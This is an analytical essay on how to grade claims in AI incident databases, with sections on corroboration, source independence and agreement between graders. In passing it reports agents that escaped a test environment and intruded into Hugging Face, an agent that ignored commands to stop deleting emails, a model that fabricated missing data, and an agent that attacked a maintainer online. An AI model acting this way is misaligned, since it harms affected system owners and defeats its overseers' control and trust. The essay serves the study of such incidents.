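# Grading Reported AI Incidents: Corroboration, Qualification, Revalidation and the Limits of Counting

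## AI incident reports and the records that collect them

AI incident reports describe events in which an AI system harmed someone, came close to doing so, or acted outside the limits its operators had set. Several public databases collect them, much as aviation authorities collect accident reports and security researchers catalog software flaws. An entry shows that someone reported an event, but some of its statements about the event may be false.

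The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive with human editors. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives as the archive's governing principle that it "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories automatically. Its disclaimer, in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, states that the OECD does not verify the articles. An entry in these databases may rest on a court's finding or a single social media post, and a count of entries gives both the same weight.

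### What the terms mean

The OECD published its definitions of AI incidents and hazards in May 2024, after more than 18 months of discussion among experts and officials. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD article that introduced them, defines an *AI incident* as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event that "could plausibly lead" to any of these.

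AIID defines incidents differently. Atherton and McGregor describe an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. In a near harm, the system helped start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, but something outside the system stopped it. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the event is a near harm. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually isn't, because a built-in safeguard worked. AIID calls a harm or near harm an *issue* if it has yet to occur or nobody has detected it. A paper showing that a class of models is open to a theoretical attack would be an issue.

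AIID counts Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an incident, but under the OECD's definitions the episode is a hazard. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, cite it, as AIID's Incident 8, as behaviour that would have caused harm but for other factors in the surroundings. That is enough for an incident in AIID, whereas the OECD requires actual harm. Kevin Paeth and Sean McGregor of AIID sat on the OECD working group that informed the definitions, according to UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety Research Institute Helps Define AI Safety Terminology*. Paeth and colleagues expected to bring AIID's "issues" into line with the OECD's "hazards", but the guide of October 2026 still uses "issues", and changing the term would still leave near misses classed as incidents in AIID.

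Allegations cause a less obvious mismatch between databases. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed suspicions that a candidate in South Korea's tax accountant exam had cheated with AI-enabled smart glasses. The monitor's software labelled the case a hazard because the allegations were unconfirmed and no harm had been established. AIID's definition covers alleged harm, so its editors could have recorded the same case as an incident. The hazard label groups cheating that may already have happened with cheating that might happen later, although these are very different uncertainties for anyone weighing evidence.

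Neither definition quite fits a case in which an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools) strays from its assignment but harms nobody. A working definition of an AI incident that covers such cases is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm or to an action outside its permitted scope.

In AIID's usage, a *report* is a source document such as a news article, a court filing or a company's disclosure. The *incident ID* is the editors' own short account of the event, and many reports can share one ID. A *claim* is one checkable statement within a report: that the event occurred, who acted, what harm followed, or why. In November 2026, OECD listed the case of a University of Chicago law professor whose lecture notes and syllabus disappeared while Anthropic's model Claude was doing a routine edit. The story contains at least four claims: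 files vanished; Claude deleted them, rather than the professor or some other program; they held a year's worth of notes; and he later got them back. A backup could settle the first and last claims without showing whether Claude deleted the files.

### How the public records collect entries

Anyone may send AIID a report, and an editor decides how to handle it. The editor asks whether the source describes a specific event, whether it identifies an AI system, whether there was harm or credible near harm, and whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without that system. One source is enough evidence if it supports the essential facts of the event and the editor can express the remaining doubt without speculating. The editor then checks whether the event already has an entry. For example, a regulator's notice about a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance goes into the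 existing entry for the blockage.

AIID grades incidents only through the wording of their titles. Editors write "reportedly" or "allegedly" while a fact rests on a source's word, and state it directly once a court has made a finding or a company has admitted the event. Most of the new titles in Atherton (2026), the *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July 2026, include such a hedge. These hedges can be imprecise. In the title of Incident 1542, an agent "Reportedly Tried to Delete" the emails of a Meta safety researcher despite her commands to stop, and a reader cannot tell whether the doubt applies to the deletion, the commands or both. The archive's contents also depend on where its editors look. Atherton describes how reports of manipulated election media led him back through Kosovo's local press, and he warns against treating the resulting run of entries as a measure of frequency.

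The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) works without an editor. Under the procedure the OECD introduced in November 2024, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. A small language model discards the AI-related clusters that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the cluster takes the majority label, so an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. Another model compares each new summary with the ten closest ones already in the monitor and decides whether they belong together. Articles can join a cluster for four days, and later ones are likely to appear as separate events.

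The label reflects how newspapers framed the story, and a correction published two weeks later may well create a new entry and leave the old one unchanged. The four-day rule can also miss duplicates. For example, the suspicions about the tax accountant exam appear in two entries with the same date.

AIM also includes many items that AIID would reject. The hazards OECD listed in November 2026 included a Munich start-up's $30 million funding round for military drone software and a Federal Reserve governor's warning about jobs. OECD also listed a breach of account data at Anthropic's Claude service as an incident, although the intruder, an outside security firm, had exploited a flaw in third-party software. Atherton and McGregor exclude leaks caused by conventional security failures rather than by an AI component, so the breach would probably not qualify for AIID.

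Anyone may submit an entry to AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), and human reviewers look at it before publication. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compare AIAAIC with AIID. They quote AIAAIC's definition of an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, so an event that never becomes public does not count as an incident. AIAAIC also records controversies. The entries that Agarwal and Nene examined include OpenAI's scraping of YouTube to train GPT-4, and scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions. They judge that the second does not meet the OECD's definition.

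The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents already reported in AIID. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language model reads the reports and labels each incident by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. The labels make the archive easier to search, but they add no evidence that the incidents happened. They are also matters of judgement. In a pilot check described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity of harm was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Several models reached at least that level of agreement when the team compared them with the labels the two reviewers later settled on, but that is a low bar and ten incidents is a very small sample.

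The newest of the five, ai-incidents.eu, merges records from other collections. The Austrian newspaper Heute reported that the site launched with records from seven sources, including AIID, the OECD's monitor (AIM), the security database MITRE ATLAS and a collection of AI-invented material in court cases. City Update GmbH, a Düsseldorf company that develops AI products for businesses, runs the site. A robotaxi collision that appears in both AIID and AIM can produce two or more records here.

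| Record | What one entry stands for | Size | Date | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | An event, as editors have bounded it | Numbering had reached 1,618 | End of July 2026 | Atherton |
| OECD AIM | A cluster of news articles about an incident or a hazard | About 19,011 | Mid-November 2026 | OECD |
| AIAAIC | An incident or a controversy | 905 | 5 May 2024 | Agarwal and Nene |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | An AIID incident with added labels | 1,600 | November 2026 | MIT AI Risk Initiative |
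| ai-incidents.eu | A record taken over from another collection | 25,824 | October 2026 | Heute |

Adding these figures together would not give a meaningful total. The MIT tracker's 1,600 incidents come from AIID, and the collection with the largest number in the table has the weakest basis for treating its entries as distinct events. AIID's editors also merge and retire entries, so its highest ID is only roughly the number of incidents.

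### Who reports, and what each source can see

According to its operator, ai-incidents.eu marks whether an entry is based on a provider's statement, an affected person's account or an independent investigation. Government bodies and the press should have their own categories, because they learn about events in different ways.

Developers hold logs, know which version of a model was running and under what instructions, and can often follow one customer's activity over time. Few outsiders could have made Google's allegation that an operation called Outsider Enterprise used Gemini to build phishing sites (AIID Incident 1534). But developers see far less of what happened to the people affected, and they have to consider lawsuits and their reputations. Atherton and McGregor therefore regard an institution's own documents as potentially authoritative on what it said or did, but possibly self-protective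 on who was responsible. The same applies to a law firm or taxi operator that uses someone else's model, except that it usually has fewer of the logs.

Victims can usually document the harm more easily than the use of AI. A man in Washington State who was the victim of a $13,000 extortion scam in March 2026 can document the call and the money. He could hardly establish by listening whether a machine generated the voice that sounded like his daughter, and AIID's title for the case includes the words "Purported AI-Generated Voice".

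Government bodies, including courts and regulators, can often compel people to produce documents, and their findings carry legal weight, but they examine only what falls within their mandate. A judge can establish that a brief cites a nonexistent case, for example, but may not need to find out which tool generated it. A complaint filed in court is still only one party's account until the court rules on it. If the parties settle without an admission, AIID continues to list the wrongdoing as alleged.

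Independent investigators, such as academics, security firms and campaign groups, can test a system repeatedly and measure how often it fails, but it is harder for them to observe whether anyone was harmed in the real world. Podqi, a firm that sells intellectual-property protection, found that the chatbot Perplexity recommended fake or risky shops in 15 per cent of cases, ChatGPT in 8 per cent and Gemini in 4 per cent. The OECD labelled this an incident with realised harm, although the summary in its monitor includes no report of a shopper losing money. Investigators can also make mistakes. AIID's Incident 1587 concerns an AI-assisted threat report by the company Koi Security that allegedly led to the blocking of another firm's web domains.

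Journalists can talk to all of these people and compare their accounts, but they seldom see the logs and often depend on partial access or anonymous sources. AIM draws only on what journalists publish, and OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that many incidents never become public. Atherton and McGregor find that the strongest entries often combine a primary document with independent reporting.

### Why grading became pressing in 2026

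From July 2026, developers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a series of cases in which agents under test had reached real systems. One was an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such cases are hard to handle under older record-keeping rules. AIID presumptively excludes failures that stay inside testing, so whether there is an incident to record can depend on whether the agent got out of its test environment. The organisation that ran the test usually holds most of the evidence about this, and the owner of the affected system may have noticed little or nothing. Governments have begun to legislate on the basis of such accounts. In November 2026 the OECD listed Australia's decision to create an AI safety regulator, with powers to demand rapid incident reports and impose penalties, after an OpenAI agent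 breached a health department website in June.

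## Four grades for the claims in an incident report

According to a news headline, an AI agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The headline may have been right that a season was gone but wrong about who deleted it, and a single grade for the whole incident would hide that difference.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which cites the case, collects 253 incidents involving AI agents and recreates 96 of them in test environments. Language models checked each record against a primary source, corrected 76 records, and found only 2 that the source contradicted. Incident records therefore seem to be partly wrong far more often than entirely wrong, although some of the errors may have come from the collection's own summaries.

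An incident report can contain up to five kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence. A backup or a public web page may be enough to show that the event occurred. Attribution, the claim that a particular AI system performed the action, requires evidence tying the action to that system rather than to a person or another program using the same account. A claim of harm requires evidence from whoever suffered it. A claim about cause usually needs a comparison, such as rerunning the task with one instruction changed. A claim about frequency needs a denominator, meaning the number of runs, users or hours in which the event could have happened.

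Good evidence for one of these claims may be useless for another. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, makes this point about AI agents' logs. A log that nobody has tampered with can show that an agent sent a file, but it can't show whether the file contained protected data unless someone has recorded what kind of data it was. It also can't show whether a person could have stepped in unless it records who had the authority to do so and how much time they had.

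*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of agent incidents, describes a case where the evidence splits this way. An agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, after he rejected its proposed code change. Anyone could read the post. But the agent's anonymous operator later came forward, and Lemieux and Abouzeid have low confidence that the agent acted autonomously. Such doubts are common. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) flags the AI system's role as debatable in 113 of its 487 records.

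The hedges in AIID's titles already mark some of these distinctions. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to keep hedging a disputed cause or harm even after a company has admitted the event. An evidence record, a dated collection of claims linked to their sources, can store the same distinctions in fields that readers can search and count.

### Entry conditions

| Grade | Question | A claim enters when | Not enough |
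|---|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | What else supports it? | At least one further source supports it with evidence that does not derive from the first | A second article that repeats the first |
| Qualified | How far does it reach? | The evidence supports it only under stated conditions, or in a narrower form than first reported | A hedge such as "reportedly" |
| Contested | Who disputes it? | A party has offered evidence against it or a rival explanation, and nothing has settled the dispute | A bare denial |
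| Superseded | Is it still current? | A later finding corrects and replaces it, and the earlier version stays on record | A later report that only adds detail |

Corroboration applies to one claim at a time. A victim's server logs can corroborate that an intrusion took place without corroborating the developer's account of why its model did it. A claim loses the corroborated grade if the second source turns out to have relied on the first.

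A qualified claim has to state its condition precisely enough for a reader to tell whether a new case meets it. In July 2026, for example, AISI found that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, with internet access deliberately open and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. A claim based on this result should give both the count and those settings, because "agents sometimes misbehave" is too vague to check.

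The bar for grading a claim as contested is deliberately low: a party must have offered evidence against it. If a bare denial were enough, a company could downgrade any claim about its product by issuing a press statement. *FactReview* (2026), a system for checking claims in scientific papers, sets a higher bar in one of its rules, which marks a claim "Questioned" when the evidence for and against it is equally strong. Someone has to weigh the evidence before applying that rule. The contested grade skips this step, which makes it easier to apply consistently but lets in weak challenges, so the record should describe the challenge as well as marking that one exists.

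Whether a claim is qualified or superseded depends on what happens to its original wording. Suppose a newspaper writes that a model ignores commands to stop, but the laboratory reported that the model did so only when it had a particular tool. The newspaper's claim is qualified. If the laboratory later finds that a logging error produced the result, the claim is superseded. If a later finding shows that the broad claim was false but a narrower one holds, the broad claim is superseded and the narrower one is added as a new, qualified claim. Nobody should edit the old sentence, because other people may already have quoted it.

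### Four fields or one label

A claim can have several grades at once because the grades measure different things. Suppose two laboratories independently find that an agent deletes files only when its confirmation step is off. The claim that the agent deletes files would then be both corroborated and qualified. If a third laboratory published evidence that a bug in the shared test software explains both results, the claim would also be contested.

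If each of the four grades is a yes-or-no field, a claim can be in 16 states. To show one label per claim, a database needs a rule for which grade takes precedence. A sensible order would be superseded, contested, qualified, then corroborated, with "uncorroborated" for claims that have none of the four grades. Eight of the 16 states would then appear as superseded, four as contested, two as qualified, and one each as corroborated and uncorroborated. A reader who saw "contested" could not tell whether the claim was supported by two independent investigations or only by a press release.

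*Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) sorts a benchmark's headline claims into retained, restricted, unverifiable and withdrawn, with each claim's most serious defect deciding its status. This precedence rule suits readers with a single decision to make, such as whether a result is still safe to cite. It works less well for incidents, because different readers want different things from the same record. An insurer, for example, may care whether the harm is well established even while the cause is in dispute.

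No published scheme appears to use all four labels, so these are working definitions. The nearest match comes from outside the study of AI incidents. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (Miracle, Georgiou and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that tracks an organisation's conclusions as its evidence changes. Each conclusion is proposed, accepted, contested, retracted or superseded. A precedence rule picks this single label, but the software also has to keep the history behind it, because a contested claim must return to its earlier status once the conflict ends.

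Their "accepted" is weaker than "corroborated", because the software can accept a claim automatically if its evidence comes from at least two distinct documents and nothing contradicts it. Two newspaper articles based on the same company statement could meet that test. The software also has no label for scope, although it stores any unproven assumptions beside the claim.

Janssen's report includes a register that grades the evidence for each of its own claims from A to E, with separate fields for the type of claim and how much of the argument depends on it. The separate fields are a good model, but grade E covers claims that are "unverified or perishable", which combines claims that nobody has checked with claims that may soon be out of date. Those problems need different remedies, so the four grades separate them.

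### The uncorroborated self-report

A developer might announce that one of its models misbehaved during training. None of the four grades applies to that claim if no outsider saw the misbehavior, nobody disputes the announcement, the developer attaches no conditions and no later finding has replaced it.

Claims like this need an explicit "uncorroborated" label, because readers may take a blank field to mean there is no problem. The label doesn't mean the claim is false or even doubtful. Companies have little obvious reason to invent embarrassing failures, and a developer with complete logs may be the only party able to describe what its model did. But the developer could have left something out or misread the logs, and outsiders would struggle to find out.

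*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes that people who report incidents mark each piece of information as known, estimated or unknown, and link their first report to later ones. Both ideas would make grading easier, but a fact that a developer marks as known is still uncorroborated if no other source supports it.

Self-reports of this kind make up much of the record for 2026. Lemieux and Abouzeid rate their incidents on four dimensions: the setting, the independence of the source, their confidence that an autonomous agent performed the action, and their confidence in the stated cause. Of the 16 rows in their table, eight list the developer as the only source, and a ninth rests on a developer's research post. The count rises to 11 if it includes one row supported only by the developer's account and press coverage, and another where an outside review is still under way. Some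 rows cover several incidents, so these counts do not give shares of all the incidents in the study.

In seven of the eight developer-only rows, Lemieux and Abouzeid have high confidence that an agent performed the action. Their confidence in the cause is low in six of the eight and medium in the other two. This is a reasonable way to read a self-report, since it is much easier to tell from logs which model acted than why. Under the four grades, though, attribution in all eight is uncorroborated. An attribution can merit high confidence and still lack independent support, and readers need to know both.

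### What other rating schemes measure

The confidence scale in Lemieux and Abouzeid's table has no place for disputes or revisions, so they add them in brackets. They rate the stated cause of the Hugging Face intrusion as "Medium (contested)" and that of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents as "Medium (revised)", because the company changed its explanation. Without these notes, a medium rating could mean thin evidence, good evidence on both sides of an argument or a recent correction.

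Similar words can mean something different in another scheme. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audits 22 incident reports and grades the evidence for each answer. "High" means that the auditor obtained and read the primary report. "Medium" means that he could read it only in part or through another source that quoted it, and "Low" means that only press or blog coverage exists. Eighteen incidents have a High grade and four have a Medium.

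These grades measure how well the auditor could see what the report said, and the report could still be wrong. In one incident, an OpenAI model used a leaked access key and then fabricated the data it had failed to find. Bouke grades the incident High because he read OpenAI's account. Lemieux and Abouzeid list the developer as the only source for the incident and have low confidence in the cause. The two ratings don't conflict because they measure different things, but anyone who merged the datasets and read "High" as "well supported" would greatly overestimate the evidence for this incident.

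Intelligence analysts faced a similar problem long ago, and NATO's rating system gives each item a letter for the source and a number for the information. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source whose reliability nobody can judge. The numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information whose truth nobody can judge. The two ratings are independent, so a doubtful item from a usually reliable source gets a B4.

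A rating of 1 is close to "corroborated". The letter is harder to transfer because a developer's reliability depends on the claim. It may be an excellent source on which model was running but a poor one on what a stranger lost. The numbers from 2 to 5 express how likely the information is to be true, which the four grades don't. But the NATO system can't record that a claim holds only under certain conditions or that a later finding has replaced it.

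Medicine has a more elaborate system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Assessors rate the certainty of the body of evidence for each outcome separately, as high, moderate, low or very low. A drug may therefore have high-certainty evidence that it lowers blood pressure and low-certainty evidence that it prevents deaths. Much the same reasoning supports grading the claims in an incident report instead of the incident as a whole.

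Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Assessors can lower the rating for five reasons:

- risk of bias in how researchers carried out the studies
- inconsistent results between studies
- indirect evidence, for example from a different kind of patient
- imprecise estimates, often because the studies were small
- publication bias, where unwelcome results stay unpublished.

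They can raise it if the effect is large, if a bigger dose produces a bigger effect, or if the known sources of distortion would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

Several of these reasons apply to claims about why an AI system misbehaved. A test with safeguards switched off is only indirect evidence about the product customers use, and claims often receive the qualified grade for this reason. Misbehaviour can also vary with a setting, as an effect varies with dose. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face intrusion charts how often agents took part in an unauthorised message board. As Bouke reads it, participation was about zero at the three lowest settings of reasoning effort and rose to about 7 per cent at the highest. A steady increase like this is better evidence that reasoning effort played a part than a single comparison would be.

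GRADE still compresses everything into one level of certainty, so a reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether the studies were small or contradicted each other. Its requirement that assessors give a reason whenever they change a rating is more useful for incident records. Anyone who changes the grade of a claim should also give a reason, with a date and a source.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. A parcel company uses a coding agent, made by an outside vendor, to clean up its order database.

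On 3 March the parcel company writes online that the agent permanently deleted 40,000 live records after ignoring a clear instruction to leave live data alone. It cites its chat history with the agent. On 10 March the vendor confirms from its own monitoring that the records disappeared, but blames a script that an employee ran from the same account. It publishes the script.

On 7 April the firm that hosts the database publishes session logs showing that the agent made the deletion, and reports restoring 38,500 records from a backup. The vendor accepts the logs but now argues, quoting the instruction, that its wording was ambiguous. The vendor also publishes its own tests, in which the agent deleted live data in 4 of 200 runs without a confirmation step and in none of 200 runs with one.

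On 20 May, an accountant who has compared bank payments with the database confirms that 1,500 orders are missing. The same day, a university laboratory that designed its own test reports deletions in 5 of 200 runs without the confirmation step and in none of 200 with it.

| Claim (invented case) | 3 March | 10 March | 7 April | 20 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: live records vanished | Uncorroborated | Corroborated | Corroborated | Corroborated |
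| Attribution: the agent deleted them | Uncorroborated | Uncorroborated, contested | Corroborated | Corroborated |
| Harm: the company permanently lost 40,000 records | Uncorroborated | Uncorroborated | Superseded by "1,500 lost", which is uncorroborated | Superseded by "1,500 lost", now corroborated |
| Cause: the agent ignored a clear instruction | Uncorroborated | Uncorroborated, contested | Uncorroborated, contested | Uncorroborated, contested |
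| Frequency: the agent deletes live data in about 2 per cent of test runs | No claim yet | No claim yet | Uncorroborated, qualified | Corroborated, qualified |

A precedence rule applied to the whole incident on 20 May would label it "superseded", because one of its claims has that grade. Yet by then three parties have confirmed that records vanished, and there is strong evidence that the agent deleted them.

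The grades for the claim about cause stay the same from 10 March onwards, but the argument behind them changes. At first the vendor denies that the agent acted, which implies that the agent can't have ignored an instruction. Later the vendor accepts that the agent acted but disputes how clear the instruction was. In the software that Miracle and colleagues propose, a dispute over one claim does not spread to the claims that depend on it. For incidents, a dispute over attribution probably should spread to cause, because a claim about why the agent acted assumes that it did.

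The claim about frequency is qualified because it applies only to runs without the confirmation step, and that condition needs its own evidence. If the confirmation step made no difference, the chance that all four deletions in the vendor's tests would fall among the unconfirmed runs would be about one in 16. Adding the laboratory's tests brings the total to nine deletions and lowers that chance to about one in 500. The condition was therefore plausible on 7 April and well supported by 20 May. Neither set of tests shows how often the agent deletes data for paying customers, whose instructions and databases may be quite different.

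### Whether graders agree

The four grades are of little use if two careful people reading the same sources would assign different ones. Paeth and colleagues argue that some uncertainty is unavoidable in incident reporting, so perfect agreement is not a realistic aim. Nobody appears to have tested agreement on these four labels, but tests of other judgements about incidents have had mixed results.

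Most of them use a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) has an example. One of its authors read 100 incidents and judged whether each involved too much reliance on AI, without seeing the labels that language models had assigned. The author and the models agreed on 78 of the 100. But each had answered "yes" 37 per cent of the time, so they would have agreed on about 53 per cent by chance (0.37² + 0.63²). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible above chance. Here that is (0.78 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53), or about 0.53, which counts as moderate agreement.

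The 0.31 agreement on severity of harm in the MIT tracker's June 2026 pilot check was also a kappa, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones. The same two reviewers agreed more closely on the risk level under the EU's AI Act, for which the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports 0.56.

Four of the eight models tested did worse than chance at matching the reviewers' agreed labels for EU risk level. The team then added five clarifications to the instructions, after which Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on all five classifications. This is encouraging, but the team developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents it used for the test, and one changed answer moves the rate of exact agreement by ten percentage points. The comparison also favours the models, because the human baseline compares each reviewer with the other, mistakes included, whereas the models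 were compared with agreed labels from which discussion had presumably removed some of those mistakes.

A model's answers can also vary between runs on the same incident. Over three runs, Opus 4.6 repeated its answers 94 per cent of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 only 69 per cent. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, because a model can be wrong in the same way every time.

All of this concerns how to classify an event, whereas the four grades concern how well the evidence supports a claim about it. Bouke's audit comes closer to grading evidence. A second reader consulted the sources for all 22 incidents and answered three questions without being able to see the first reader's answers.

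| Question about the incident | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did several agents coordinate? | 86 per cent | 0.74 |
| Did the agent stop safely? | 77 per cent | 0.62 |
| Could the agent have completed its task within its permitted scope? | 55 per cent | 0.33 |

Nearly all the disagreements on the last question arose because one reader inferred an answer where the other wrote "unknown". The same would probably happen with the four grades, for example when a report doesn't mention whether safeguards were on. Bouke tightened the rule on safe stopping so that "no" required a statement that the agent had carried on, and silence counted as unknown. The coding instructions in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, go further by requiring coders to support every label with an exact quotation and enter "unknown" if they can't find one. A similar rule would suit the four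 grades, although it would leave many fields unknown.

Some published checks don't measure agreement. In the Agent Incident Registry, which admits a record only with a retrieved source and a supporting quotation, a second person reviewed all 487 records but could see the existing labels. Suppose a reviewer working independently would choose a different label in 30 out of 100 cases. If she sees the first person's labels, she may accept 25 of those as defensible and change only the five that look clearly wrong. Apparent agreement would then be 95 per cent, although independent labels would have matched in only 70 per cent of cases. The review would still be worth doing because it would catch five errors. Kumar and colleagues recognise the problem and report no agreement statistic.

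Lemieux and Abouzeid followed the stronger procedure, in which the second author coded every incident independently before the two resolved their differences. They don't report how often their initial codes matched, so readers can't tell how much the confidence ratings depend on who assigned them.

Exact entry conditions should help graders agree. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes earlier work in which reviewers could check against a registry whether a change to an entry belonged to a defined class, but did not converge when they had to confirm what priority the change deserved. Superseded is probably the easiest grade to agree on, because it depends on an identifiable later finding. Corroborated is harder, because graders have to work out where each source got its information. Qualified may be the hardest, because almost every finding has some conditions and graders must decide which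 of them matter.

A good test would give two graders the same fixed set of sources and the same list of claims, have them work without seeing each other's answers, and report agreement separately for each of the four fields. The shared list matters because graders who split a report differently would grade different sentences. The test should also include many contested and superseded claims. If 95 of 100 claims were uncontested, two graders could agree on almost all 100 without recognising the same dispute.

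## Corroboration and what makes a source independent

In July 2026 several publications reported that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the agent took tens of thousands of actions, while eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported thousands. Both figures appear in the same Hugging Face blog post, in different paragraphs, so the discrepancy is not evidence that the two articles had separate information. Mitchell's *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (2026) also relied on that post. If ten articles cite one company post, the articles and the post count as a single source.

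Three questions help to establish whether a second source is independent of the first, as the corroborated grade requires:

- Did the second source have its own data?
- Did its own analysts interpret the data?
- Was it free to publish what they found?

Separate data matters most, because an error or a gap in a set of logs can mislead everyone who reads them. Separate analysts can catch misreadings of the logs, but they can't do much about events the logs never captured. Freedom to publish also matters, because if a company can block findings, readers of a report that mentions no problem can't tell whether the investigators found none or were barred from describing one.

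A source can be independent for one claim but not for another. If a victim has its own logs but knows which model was responsible only because the developer told it, the developer is the only source for the model's identity. Independent sources also don't have to be impartial, so the two companies can corroborate each other even though both have reputations to protect.

### What a second report adds

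An example with invented numbers shows how much independence matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a rumoured incident happened. A certain kind of source would report it with probability 0.6 if it happened and 0.1 if it didn't, so a report is six times as likely if the incident happened.

The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that the event happened divided by the probability that it didn't. The reader starts with odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. One report multiplies them by six, to 1.5, which is a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6. A second, independent report multiplies them by six again, to 9, and the probability rises to 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9.

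Now suppose the second source repeats whatever the first one publishes. Its report would appear whether or not the event happened, so the odds stay at 1.5 and the probability at 0.6. The same is true of ten articles that repeat one post. A reader who mistook them for ten independent reports would multiply the odds by six for each one and put the odds that the event happened at about 15 million to one.

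Many sources fall somewhere in between. Suppose the second source copies the first half the time and otherwise investigates for itself. Once the first report is out, the chance of a second one is:

- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the event happened
- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if it didn't.

The second report therefore multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.45, which raises them from 1.5 to about 2.18, a probability of about 0.69. A copier always produces a second report and an investigator often doesn't, so a second report is more likely than not to be a copy. This is why the probability is below 0.75, the midpoint between 0.6 and 0.9.

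In another common case, a second analyst works from the first one's logs. Suppose half of all false reports arise because the logs are misleading and half because the analyst misreads them. A flawless second analyst would confirm every true report and catch every misreading, but she would still accept the false reports that come from misleading logs. Her agreement doubles the odds to 3, a probability of 0.75.

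| Second source | Chance that it agrees if the event happened | Chance that it agrees if it didn't | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Flawless analyst, same logs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Copies half the time | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Always copies | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

Limits on publication can also weaken the evidence from a published report. Suppose a company quietly commissions three independent investigations and releases one only if it supports the company's account. The chance that at least one supports the account is 0.94 if the account is true and 0.27 if it is false. After seeing a supportive report, a reader who knew about all three investigations would put the probability that the account is true at about 0.84, while a reader who thought there had been only one would put it at 0.9.

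Nobody knows the real values of these probabilities for a given newspaper or laboratory. The ordering of the table still suggests that a grader should spend more time tracing where the evidence came from than counting reports.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had entered part of the company's production infrastructure. The system had got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. Its staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, with the help of an AI model running on their own servers.

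They didn't know which model the attack had used, but suggested it might be a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or an open-weight model with none.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. They included the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had been running them with some safeguards switched off on ExploitGym, which tests whether AI agents can exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI thinks they were looking for solutions to the test, but their motive is disputed.

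In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI explained how it had made the link. It had learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's post, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, with no apparent connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and alerted Hugging Face.

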